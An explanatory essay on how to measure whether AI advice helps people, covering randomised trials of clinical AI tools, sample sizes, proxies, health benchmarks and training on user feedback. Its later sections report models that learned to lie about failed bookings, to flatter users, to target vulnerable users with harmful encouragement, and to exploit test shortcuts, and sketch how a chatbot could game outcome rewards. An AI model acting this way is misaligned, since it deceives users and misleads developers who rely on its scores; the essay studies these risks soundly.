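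The average effect of advice on a large group is easier to measure than its effect on one person. It is the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀, and a researcher can take those two averages from different people. This works only if the two sets of people would have fared alike without the advice, which is hard to ensure.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

People who ask a chatbot about chest pain are more likely to have a heart problem than people who don't, and people who ask about pensions probably save more already. So a comparison of users with non-users adds together two quantities:

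difference between users and non-users = effect of the advice on users + difference there would have been anyway

A British trial of an AI stethoscope shows that fair and unfair comparisons can give very different results. The device, which is not a chatbot, records the heart's sounds and electrical signals, and software checks them for signs of three heart conditions. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 205 GP practices either to receive the stethoscopes or to carry on as usual. Doctors in the practices with stethoscopes diagnosed new cases of heart failure at 0.94 times the rate in the other practices. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.86 to 1.02, so the stethoscopes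 made no detectable difference.

The researchers also compared patients examined with the device to similar patients at the other practices. In that comparison, the device seemed to raise the rate of diagnosis to 2.33 times the normal level. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that the BBC and the Guardian had reported this kind of comparison months before the full paper appeared, and that it is no longer randomised evidence. Doctors chose whom to examine, presumably patients whose hearts worried them. The researchers could match patients only on what was in the records, and they could link the records of only about half of those examined.

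A rough calculation suggests that the device did not cause most of the 2.33-fold difference. Doctors used it on fewer than 2% of the patients registered at their practices. If those patients were five times as likely as the rest to have undiagnosed heart failure, and the device more than doubled their diagnoses, the practices' total diagnoses would have risen by about 11%. But the randomised comparison makes a rise of more than 2% unlikely.

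### Offering advice at random

Researchers can randomly choose whom to offer a chatbot, even though they can't make people follow its advice or easily stop others from asking one. Suppose they offer a random half of 2,000 tenants facing eviction a chatbot that urges them to file a response with the court. Among tenants offered the chatbot, 60% file and 38% keep their homes. Among the rest, 20% file and 36% keep their homes.

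The 2-point difference in homes kept is the *intention-to-treat effect*. It includes everyone offered the chatbot, even those who never opened it. A court deciding whether to offer the chatbot should want this number, because some people would ignore the court's offer too. A tenant deciding whether to file would instead want to know how much difference filing makes.

The table shows how the invented numbers could arise. Researchers would see only the totals, because they can't tell which tenants belong in which row.

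| Tenants | Number in each 1,000 | Keep their homes without the offer | Keep their homes with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would file either way | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| File only if offered the chatbot | 400 | 160 | 180 |
| Would not file either way | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 380 |

The offer changed what 400 tenants did, so the 20 extra homes must all belong to them, and 20 out of 400 is 5%. Researchers can get the same answer without seeing the rows:

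effect on those whose behaviour changed = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in take-up = 2 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 5 points

Economists call this the *complier effect*. Comparing tenants who filed with tenants who didn't would give a very different answer. Among those with the offer, half of the filers kept their homes and only a fifth of the others did, so filing would appear to raise the chance of keeping a home by 30 percentage points. Most of that gap arises because the tenants who would have filed without the offer had better prospects to begin with.

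The division is valid only if the offer affects the outcome solely through the action. If the chatbot also prompts some tenants to ring the landlord and agree a payment plan, the formula counts homes saved by those calls as saved by filing. This is a serious problem for advice, because one conversation can change several things a person does. The formula also assumes that the offer discourages nobody from filing, and it gives no information about tenants whose decision to file or not would have been the same with or without the offer.

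A small difference in take-up is also a problem, because dividing the intention-to-treat effect by it magnifies any error. With a difference of 16 percentage points, as between the advice and hobby groups in the AI Security Institute's trial, a one-point error in the intention-to-treat effect becomes an error of about six points.

### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports probably the best test so far of whether a chatbot's underlying model can improve patients' health. The advice went to clinicians instead of patients, through a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. As the officer types up the visit, OpenAI's GPT-4o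 reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it detects a problem. The officer can ignore it.

The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to use the same records system without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the tool could also apply it to patients in the comparison group. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, and research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

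The main outcome was *treatment failure*, meaning that within 14 days the patient came back with the problem unresolved, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two doctors from a panel of six judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure with AI Consult were 0.77 times the odds without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). They translate this into about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to one more fits the data.

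The trial didn't show that patients benefited, but it didn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Running the model cost about 4 cents a patient. If the estimate of five fewer failures is right, that comes to about $8 in model fees for each failure avoided.

The doctors on the panel also read the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. On more specific checks, however, officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever or to start treatment for high blood pressure. They did spend about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics.

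The effect on patients may have been weak because officers often didn't follow the tool's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%, and the panel considered their response to the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Other explanations are possible. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, which leaves less to improve, and officers with and without the tool shared clinics and could learn from each other. Fourteen days is also too short for the benefits of treating high blood pressure to appear.

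### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

There were slightly more failures with AI Consult in the raw figures, but fewer after adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups of officers' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

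That matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics, for instance because their patients are sicker. The table combines the real patient numbers from those two clinics with invented failure rates.

| | Patients without AI Consult | Failure rate | Patients with AI Consult | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 4.0% | 1,088 | 3.2% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 1.0% | 90 | 0.8% |
| Both clinics | 986 | 2.2% | 1,178 | 3.0% |

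In this example, the tool prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic, yet the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients whose officers had it were at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing officers with others at the same clinic removes the problem, and adjusting for the clinic makes roughly the same comparison.

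The adjusted result is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model, and with only 196 failures across 16 clinics, there is little data on any one clinic. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### The earlier study of the same tool

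Penda had already tried AI Consult with a random half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that visits with the tool had 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

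OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. Its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) estimates that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone. The estimate is based on doctors' ratings of visit notes, so it doesn't show that 29,000 people would be healthier. Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visits, and 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

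In both the study of errors and the later trial of AI Consult, doctors who read the notes found clear improvements, and patients did slightly better by an amount that chance could explain. The study of errors seems more favourable to AI Consult mainly because the two summaries give these results in a different order.

Korom and colleagues also found that clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits in which its first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, and it barely changed among clinicians who couldn't see the signals. This learning violates the assumption behind the complier effect, because some patients benefited from what their clinician had learned from earlier alerts, even if no alert appeared during their own visit. Dividing the benefit by the share of visits in which a clinician followed an alert would therefore overstate the effect of following one.

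### How many people a trial needs

The Kenyan trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, and a short derivation shows how much larger it would have to be. Suppose each of two groups has n people and a proportion p of them have the bad outcome. The random error in the difference between the groups has a typical size of √(2p(1−p)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual threshold, researchers need δ to be about 2.8 times that error (1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80%). Setting δ equal to 2.8 × √(2p(1−p)/n) and solving for n gives:

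n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

The table applies the formula to the outcomes in the Kenyan trial, taking p as the average of the two rates.

| Fall to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure from 2% to 1% | 2,400 |
| Treatment failure from 2% to 1.5% | 11,000 |
| Treatment failure from 2% to 1.74% | 43,000 |
| Death or hospital admission from 0.4% to 0.3% | 56,000 |

These numbers are too low for a trial that randomises clinicians. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so a second patient adds less information than a patient of another clinician would. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the sample size by 1.5.

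They designed the trial around the first row, hoping that the tool would halve treatment failures. That was optimistic, because many failures depend on things a clinician can't control, such as whether the patient takes the medicine. The effect in the second row is close to the benefit they estimated, and confirming it would take about 33,000 patients after the correction. The third row assumes that failures fall by 13%, in line with the fall in treatment errors in the earlier study. Even if failures did fall in proportion to errors, a trial the size of the Kenyan one would usually miss the effect.

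A difference in deaths and admissions is even harder to detect. In the group without AI Consult, 17 patients (0.4%) died or were admitted, compared with 14 (0.3%) in the group with it. Detecting that difference would take 112,000 people, or about 167,000 after correcting for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues report that PATH, the health charity that sponsored the trial, hired two outside academics to calculate the sample needed, who put it at more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, puts the number at about 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The team decided not to extend the trial.

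Because the formula squares δ, partial take-up greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. If an offer changes the behaviour of only 40% of people, as in the tenants example, the effect on the whole group is 40% as large and the trial needs about six times as many people. For the same reason, an investment adviser's small advantage can take centuries to show in returns.

### When a proxy can replace the outcome

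Trials of rare outcomes have to be large, so researchers would like to measure a proxy that changes sooner and more often. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a proxy can legitimately stand in for the outcome. The treatment has to change the proxy, and the proxy has to predict the outcome. The most demanding condition is that the treatment's whole effect passes through the proxy, so that among people with the same proxy value, those who had the treatment do no better or worse than those who didn't.

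After a heart attack, patients with extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later measured deaths and found that two of the drugs increased them, even though they suppressed the extra beats.

A single proxy rarely accounts for the whole effect, but several together might. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining them into a *surrogate index*. A researcher uses older data that include both the short-term measures and the late outcome to work out a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures, then applies it to both groups in a new experiment. The difference between the two groups' predicted outcomes is the estimate of the late effect. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California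 and found that a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate the effect over nine years. The method requires that the short-term measures together account for the whole effect and that the old formula holds for the new people.

Note quality meets the first of Prentice's conditions, because both studies at Penda found that AI Consult improved it. The evidence that better notes predict better health is weak. In the earlier study, doctors found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of patients who answered the phone still felt unwell eight days later. Most of the errors evidently did no harm that a patient would notice within a week. The doctors also agreed only modestly about which notes contained an error.

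Korom and colleagues report that patients were less likely to go on to seek care elsewhere when a doctor judged that the clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than when all the medicines were judged appropriate (12.3%). This result doesn't support using the notes as a proxy, but it doesn't prove that they are a bad one. Patients may have been more satisfied when they left with an antibiotic, which would make seeking care elsewhere a poor measure of health.

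*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether better notes mean better care. Health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, examined patients and wrote a plan for each, then revised it after reading feedback from an AI model. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated each patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Other doctors, who had never met the patients, judged some of the plans from the written notes.

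The health workers found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The doctors who had only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Of the tests that would have come back negative, the health workers ordered fewer for malaria after the feedback but more for urinary infections and anaemia. They were not significantly more likely to detect any of the three conditions.

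The judgment of a doctor at the clinic isn't a health outcome either, and the health workers knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. But both plans for each patient had the same limitations, so the comparison is fair. It suggests that AI can improve what a clinician writes without much improving what the clinician would do. If so, notes don't meet Prentice's last condition.

A surrogate index built from notes would probably fail for the same reason. In old records, a thorough note is a sign of a thorough clinician. Once a pop-up asks for missing details, a note may be thorough only because of the pop-up, in which case a formula based on the old records would predict better health than patients actually get.

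Proxies are safer when the AI can't improve them by only changing what someone writes. Blood pressure is a good proxy because many trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Interest paid on a debt is better because it is part of what the borrower cares about. For a tenant, avoiding a default judgment is a weaker proxy because she may still lose at trial.

### Experiments by developers

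A trial of 112,000 people would be very large for a chain of clinics, but OpenAI could run one with fewer than one in 2,000 of the people it says ask ChatGPT about health each week. A developer can also randomise individual users, which avoids most of the loss of information from clustering.

The simplest method is to stagger the release of a new version, which developers often do anyway. If they pick at random which users get it this month and which get it next month, the difference in outcomes during the first month is the intention-to-treat effect of the new version. Penda's first rollout of AI Consult worked similarly. Comparing two versions doesn't show whether the chatbot is better than no chatbot, because both groups have one. To learn that, a developer would have to randomise something people don't have yet, such as access in a new country or a reminder to book the appointment the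 chatbot recommended.

The developer can compare the two groups fairly only until the second group gets the new version, so a one-month delay gives one month of outcomes. That is long enough to see a missed deadline or a hospital visit but not how a pension turns out, so a developer interested in pensions would again need a proxy. Holding back a small random group for a year would help, although those users would have to use an old model all that time.

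The larger difficulty is that most developers don't see outcomes. They could ask users, but Tan and colleagues found that few people answer follow-up questions. The new version might also change who replies. Linked medical records would provide better evidence, as would a hospital or insurer that sends back only the totals for each group.

All of this means experimenting on people who came for help. For a study published in 2014, Facebook researchers and academic colleagues altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread. They relied on the company's data policy for consent, and after a public outcry the journal published an expression of concern. Changing advice about chest pain could do much more harm than changing a news feed.

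The two studies at Penda handled consent differently. For the first, an ethics committee decided that patients didn't need to agree to the study, because they had already signed a general form allowing research on their anonymised records and Penda would have rolled out the tool in the same way without the research. For the later trial, research assistants asked each patient beforehand, and Agweyu and colleagues report that only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (about 3%) refused. A message on a screen would probably persuade far fewer people to take part than a research assistant in a waiting room, but that isn't a good reason not to ask.

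Withholding a new version can seem worse than releasing it, even when its overall effect is unknown. In Penda's first study, AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see it, so that researchers could compare the two groups. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool had raised several red alerts. Korom and colleagues think the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. An infant in the group whose clinicians had access to the tool also died after red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen because the display was still unreliable. Nobody knew at the time whether the tool did more good than harm overall, and the later trial didn't settle it.

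Randomly delaying a new version for some users is defensible when the developer doesn't know whether it is safer than the old one. A developer that believes the new version is safer shouldn't hold it back to measure the difference, and one that suspects it is worse shouldn't release it to anyone. When the developer is unsure, releasing it to everyone at once exposes more people to any harm and makes the harm harder to detect. It seems reasonable to randomise the order of release if an independent committee has approved the plan and can stop it early. A developer that asks people for their medical, court or bank records should also tell them about the experiment. Those who agree will differ from those who refuse, so the result may not apply to everyone, but the comparison among the volunteers will still be fair.

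## What developers grade and train on in place of outcomes

Developers release new models every few months, and a trial with 100,000 patients would take far longer. So they mostly judge advice by grading the replies, and they train models on similar grades or on what people say they like.

### Grading a reply against a rubric

The best-known test of health advice is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 with 5,000 conversations and rubrics written by 262 physicians. The tested model writes the next reply in each conversation, and another AI model checks it against the physicians' criteria. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes something harmful. The reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

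Suppose doctors wrote this rubric for the man with chest pain. The criteria and points are invented.

| What the reply should do | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Ask whether the pain has spread | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explain the signs of a heart attack | 3 | No | Yes |
| Mention other possible causes | 2 | No | Yes |
| Score | 20 | 50% | 50% |

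He might lose time reading the long reply, so the short one might save his life. Doctors could fix this example by giving more points for the ambulance advice, but they would have to guess how many, because HealthBench has no data on what patients do after reading a reply.

The original grader was GPT-4.1, which agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Its score is therefore a fair substitute for a doctor's opinion of the reply, and much cheaper, since The Decoder puts the number of HealthBench criteria at about 48,000. But a good average can include bad replies, and a user normally sees only one reply. TechRound reports that when a model answered the same HealthBench question 16 times, the worst reply could score a third below the average.

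### The latest scores

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, tests replies to clinicians rather than to patients. It has 525 cases, which *MDIA* (2026) reports were selected from 15,079 conversations. The scores below, out of 100, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench before correcting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
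| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 58.3 | 56.9 |

The software company Vellum reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9 on HealthBench Professional and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 56.6.

OpenAI corrects HealthBench scores for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, even if the extra text doesn't help anyone. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. Astra beats GPT-5.5 only after this correction. Some correction is sensible, but a frightened man probably needs a much shorter reply than someone planning a diet, and a single rate can't allow for that.

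OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between the best models mostly reflect grading errors. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, partly because gains on that test better predict gains on OpenAI's other internal tests. This is evidence that scores on the tests rise together, which could happen without any patient being better off. The recommendation also means that OpenAI now has most confidence in a test of advice to professionals, who can spot mistakes more easily than the public.

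Doctors do worse than the models on these tests. When OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. About a third of the cases came from doctors who were trying to make the models fail, which if anything should have lowered the models' scores.

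OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary health questions. Physicians wrote replies without AI, and a separate panel compared them with the models' replies. Across 3,500 reviewed replies, the panel rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, above the physicians' replies. The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed less often than the physicians did.

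*MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models also writes the test. Even so, the results are too consistent to dismiss, and current models probably write better answers to such questions than doctors, by doctors' own standards. But patients may still do no better with a chatbot than with a doctor, who can examine them and call the next day. In the Oxford experiment, the models did far better alone than people did using them, and a high HealthBench score can't show whether a new model has narrowed that gap.

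OpenAI also monitors real conversations for factual errors. In June, it reported that the share of health replies with a flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. That could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The monitoring covers only what ChatGPT wrote, so it doesn't show what users did about it.

### Grading advice for a particular person

A grader who sees only the conversation has to judge the advice for an imaginary average user. In *Safe for Whom?*, presented at a 2026 AI safety conference, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how much this matters. In one example, someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the model recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. That advice is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

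The researchers wrote six questions on each of eight health and financial topics, based on what people ask on Reddit, and asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer them. People with professional experience in health or finance invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once without the client's profile and once with it. The table averages the ratings across the three models.

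| What the grader knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| User of low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| User of medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| User of high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. If 90% of users had low vulnerability and 10% had high vulnerability, the average rating for health advice would be about 5, almost the same as the rating from a grader who knew nothing about the users. A test that ignores who the users are can therefore produce an accurate average without showing that the advice is unsafe for one user in ten.

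To test whether users could help by saying more about themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal details to each question. They chose either the details that professionals considered most relevant to safety or those that 100 regular users of AI said they would be most likely to mention. The choice made no significant difference, because the two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five details for health and 3.75 for finance. With the added details, the ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but were still about a point lower than the ratings from a grader who didn't know the user.

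The study's main weakness is that nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts. o3 might give any advice a lower rating when the client is poor, ill and lonely. That can't explain the whole original gap, because the ratings rose when the advice changed and the client stayed the same, but it may explain part of the gap that remained. The models also had to answer immediately. A chatbot that first asked the 17-year-old a question or two might close much more of the gap, but the study didn't test this.

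### When users prefer worse advice

The easiest grade to collect is the user's reaction, as a thumbs up or a return visit. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that people approve of replies that make their judgment worse.

Researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

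The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies about half a point higher for quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

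A developer who compared the two chatbots by their ratings would choose the affirming one. Telling users to be sceptical might not help much. In another of the experiments, people trusted a reply less when they believed it came from AI, but the reply influenced them just as strongly.

The experiments are limited evidence about advice in general. There was no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Some of the 800 people may have been in the right, in which case the affirming chatbot gave them the better advice. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether any friendship recovered. The conflicts were all personal, and people may want the truth more from a doctor than from a friend.

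The same problem could easily arise in medicine, law and finance, because users rate advice before they know how it turns out. Suppose a man asks whether to lend his brother $10,000 to open a restaurant. One reply is praise for his generosity, and the other is a question about how he would pay his rent if his brother never repaid him. He may well prefer the praise when he rates them. If the restaurant closes a year later, he can't change his rating, and he may blame the location instead of the chatbot.

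Some evidence suggests that training models to be friendlier can make them less accurate about medicine. Sen's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a study in *Nature* in which five models trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and endorsed more false beliefs.

Users' complaints are more useful when they are specific. OpenAI, for example, tests new models on conversations in which users flagged a factual error and checks whether the new model repeats it. This test doesn't cover errors that users failed to notice, which are probably the most likely to hurt someone because users believed them.

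### Why code is easier to train on than advice

Developers use grades and approval for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers have often based the scores on which of two replies people prefer.

Developers can check computer code more directly, by running the model's program against a set of tests and getting a score within seconds. The model can attempt the same problem hundreds of times, and the score doesn't depend on what a user does with the program. But a model can learn to attack the check itself. OpenAI found that on the hardest problems in a hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to exploit planted shortcuts in the test's own systems 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

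In PhysicianBench, a benchmark described in *InclusionMed* (2026), AI agents carry out 100 tasks in a simulated medical records system, and programs verify some of their actions. A program can confirm that an agent ordered a blood test, but not that ordering it made a patient healthier.

Advice to the public usually can't be checked automatically. In the earlier chest-pain example, showing that the advice saved lives took about 20,000 people in each group. Using deaths to learn which of two replies is better would take at least as many people for one comparison about one problem, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply. Most of those people would also never tell the developer what happened to them.

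Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe learning from outcomes as a credit-assignment problem. The longer a reply's effects take to appear, the less feedback there is and the harder it is to tell which reply caused them. Training therefore relies on signals that are available immediately, such as whether people found the reply helpful or kept talking.

### Models that learned to manipulate users

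*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what might happen if a developer trained a model on users' approval alone. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had other AI models play its users and rate each conversation thumbs up or down. They trained the model on those ratings, collected new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

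In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

Another setting is closer to training on outcomes. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave their ratings after they had decided. The researchers designed the setting so that users who went ahead enjoyed it at first, and the model therefore learned to leave out the risks. Delaying ratings until users have seen a result doesn't protect them if the harm comes later.

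Williams and colleagues also ran a version with therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints that they were gullible or dependent on it, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sound advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none with these users.

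The researchers tried mixing safety training into the process and, separately, using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both remedies helped only in some settings, and the filter sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model, and occasionally better.

These experiments show that a model can learn to mistreat a small group of users without anyone intending it, and that average ratings would not reveal this. They don't show how often real chatbots manipulate people. The users were simulated, the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, and the model was very small by current standards.

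### Rating advice after seeing what it leads to

In 2025 Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. An AI model simulates what might happen to a user who acts on a reply, and the rater sees the simulated result before rating the reply. In the booking example, the rater would see the user turned away at the airport and would probably rate the reply lower.

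The method removes the advantage of replies that only sound good, and it doesn't require following up with real people. But it can't correct a mistake that is also in the simulation. If a model wrongly classifies a rash as harmless, it may recommend waiting and then simulate a full recovery. The simulated user may also behave unlike a real one. In the Oxford experiment, simulated patients poorly predicted which medical problems real people would get wrong.

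Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Developers would reward results such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. Users would choose whether to use this mode, could ask for a coach who challenges them or an assistant who does as they ask, and could overrule its advice. Letting users choose makes the proposal less paternalistic, but the people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to choose it.

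The proposal is a position paper, with no trained model to test. No developer appears to have published results from training a chatbot on what later happened to real people who took its advice.

### What a reward based on real results would need

To reward a chatbot for helping people out of debt, a developer would need each user's consent and a record of the user's goal from before the advice, since someone with a sick child may have good reason to borrow more. The developer should measure the results using a source the chatbot can't influence, such as bank records, and only after the advice has had time to make a difference.

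It would also need a baseline, because debts rise and fall for many reasons. Let Y be the fall in a user's debt over six months, and let X be everything the developer knew about her before she asked. A fairer reward than Y itself would be:

reward = Y − average Y for people with the same X who used the old version

If her debt fell by $900 and that average was $700, the reward would be $200. The developer should still decide at random who gets each version.

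For one person, the $200 difference would be mostly luck. If people's results typically vary by $2,000, the sample-size formula from the Kenyan trial, with the variance 2,000² in place of p(1−p), gives 16 × 2,000²/200², or 1,600 people for each version. A developer could manage that when choosing between two versions of a chatbot, but reinforcement learning would require knowing which replies to which users improved the results. Real results therefore seem much better suited to testing a finished model than to training one.

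### How a reward for results could go wrong

A developer who trained on outcomes should expect the model to find ways to raise its score without helping anyone, as some human professionals do.

The easiest way for a chatbot to raise its measured success rate without helping users more would be to influence what they report. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 users end up better off and 200 worse off, and half of each group answers a follow-up survey. The success rate in the survey is 80%, which is correct. If the chatbot is curt with people whose plans are going badly, so that only a fifth of them answer, the rate rises to 91% (400 out of 440). Just before the survey arrives, the chatbot could also tell users how much progress they have made. Using bank or medical records instead of a survey would prevent this, but only for people who agree to share them.

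A chatbot could also raise its success rate by avoiding hard cases. Suppose 700 tenants have strong cases, and 90% of them keep their homes with the chatbot's help. Another 300 have weak cases, and 30% of them keep their homes with help, compared with 10% without it. If the chatbot helps everyone, its success rate is 72%. If it tells the 300 to find a lawyer they can't afford, its success rate among the tenants it helps is 90%, but 60 more tenants lose their homes. The baseline in the formula would remove most of this incentive if the developer fixes X before the conversation begins. If X includes what the user says during the conversation, the chatbot could ask leading questions that make her case look worse than it is, so that an ordinary result looks like a success.

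The chatbot might also press people to comply. If it is rewarded when patients go to hospital, it can earn that reward effectively by frightening them. A 90-year-old man who has decided against hospital treatment would then hear about his risk of death every time he asked about his breathing. Rewarding adherence directly would be worse, since most people in the AI Security Institute's trial said they had followed advice that brought them no lasting benefit.

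Developers can limit these problems by counting everyone who asked for help, including people the chatbot turned away, and by giving no reward for adherence itself. They can also keep at least one measure of results out of training. If the measure used in training improves and the one kept out doesn't, the model has probably learned to raise its score without helping users.

### Telling the model how a good adviser behaves

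Developers can instead describe good advice and train the model to give it, regardless of what happens to the user afterwards. OpenAI already does some of this. It trains Astra on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, and on specific challenges such as responding to signs of a mental health problem.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft rules specifically for advice. The AI should advise the user but leave the decision to them. It should ask questions when it doesn't know enough, point out options the user has missed, and disagree openly without lecturing. When a decision is unusually important, it should ask whether the user should make it so quickly or alone.

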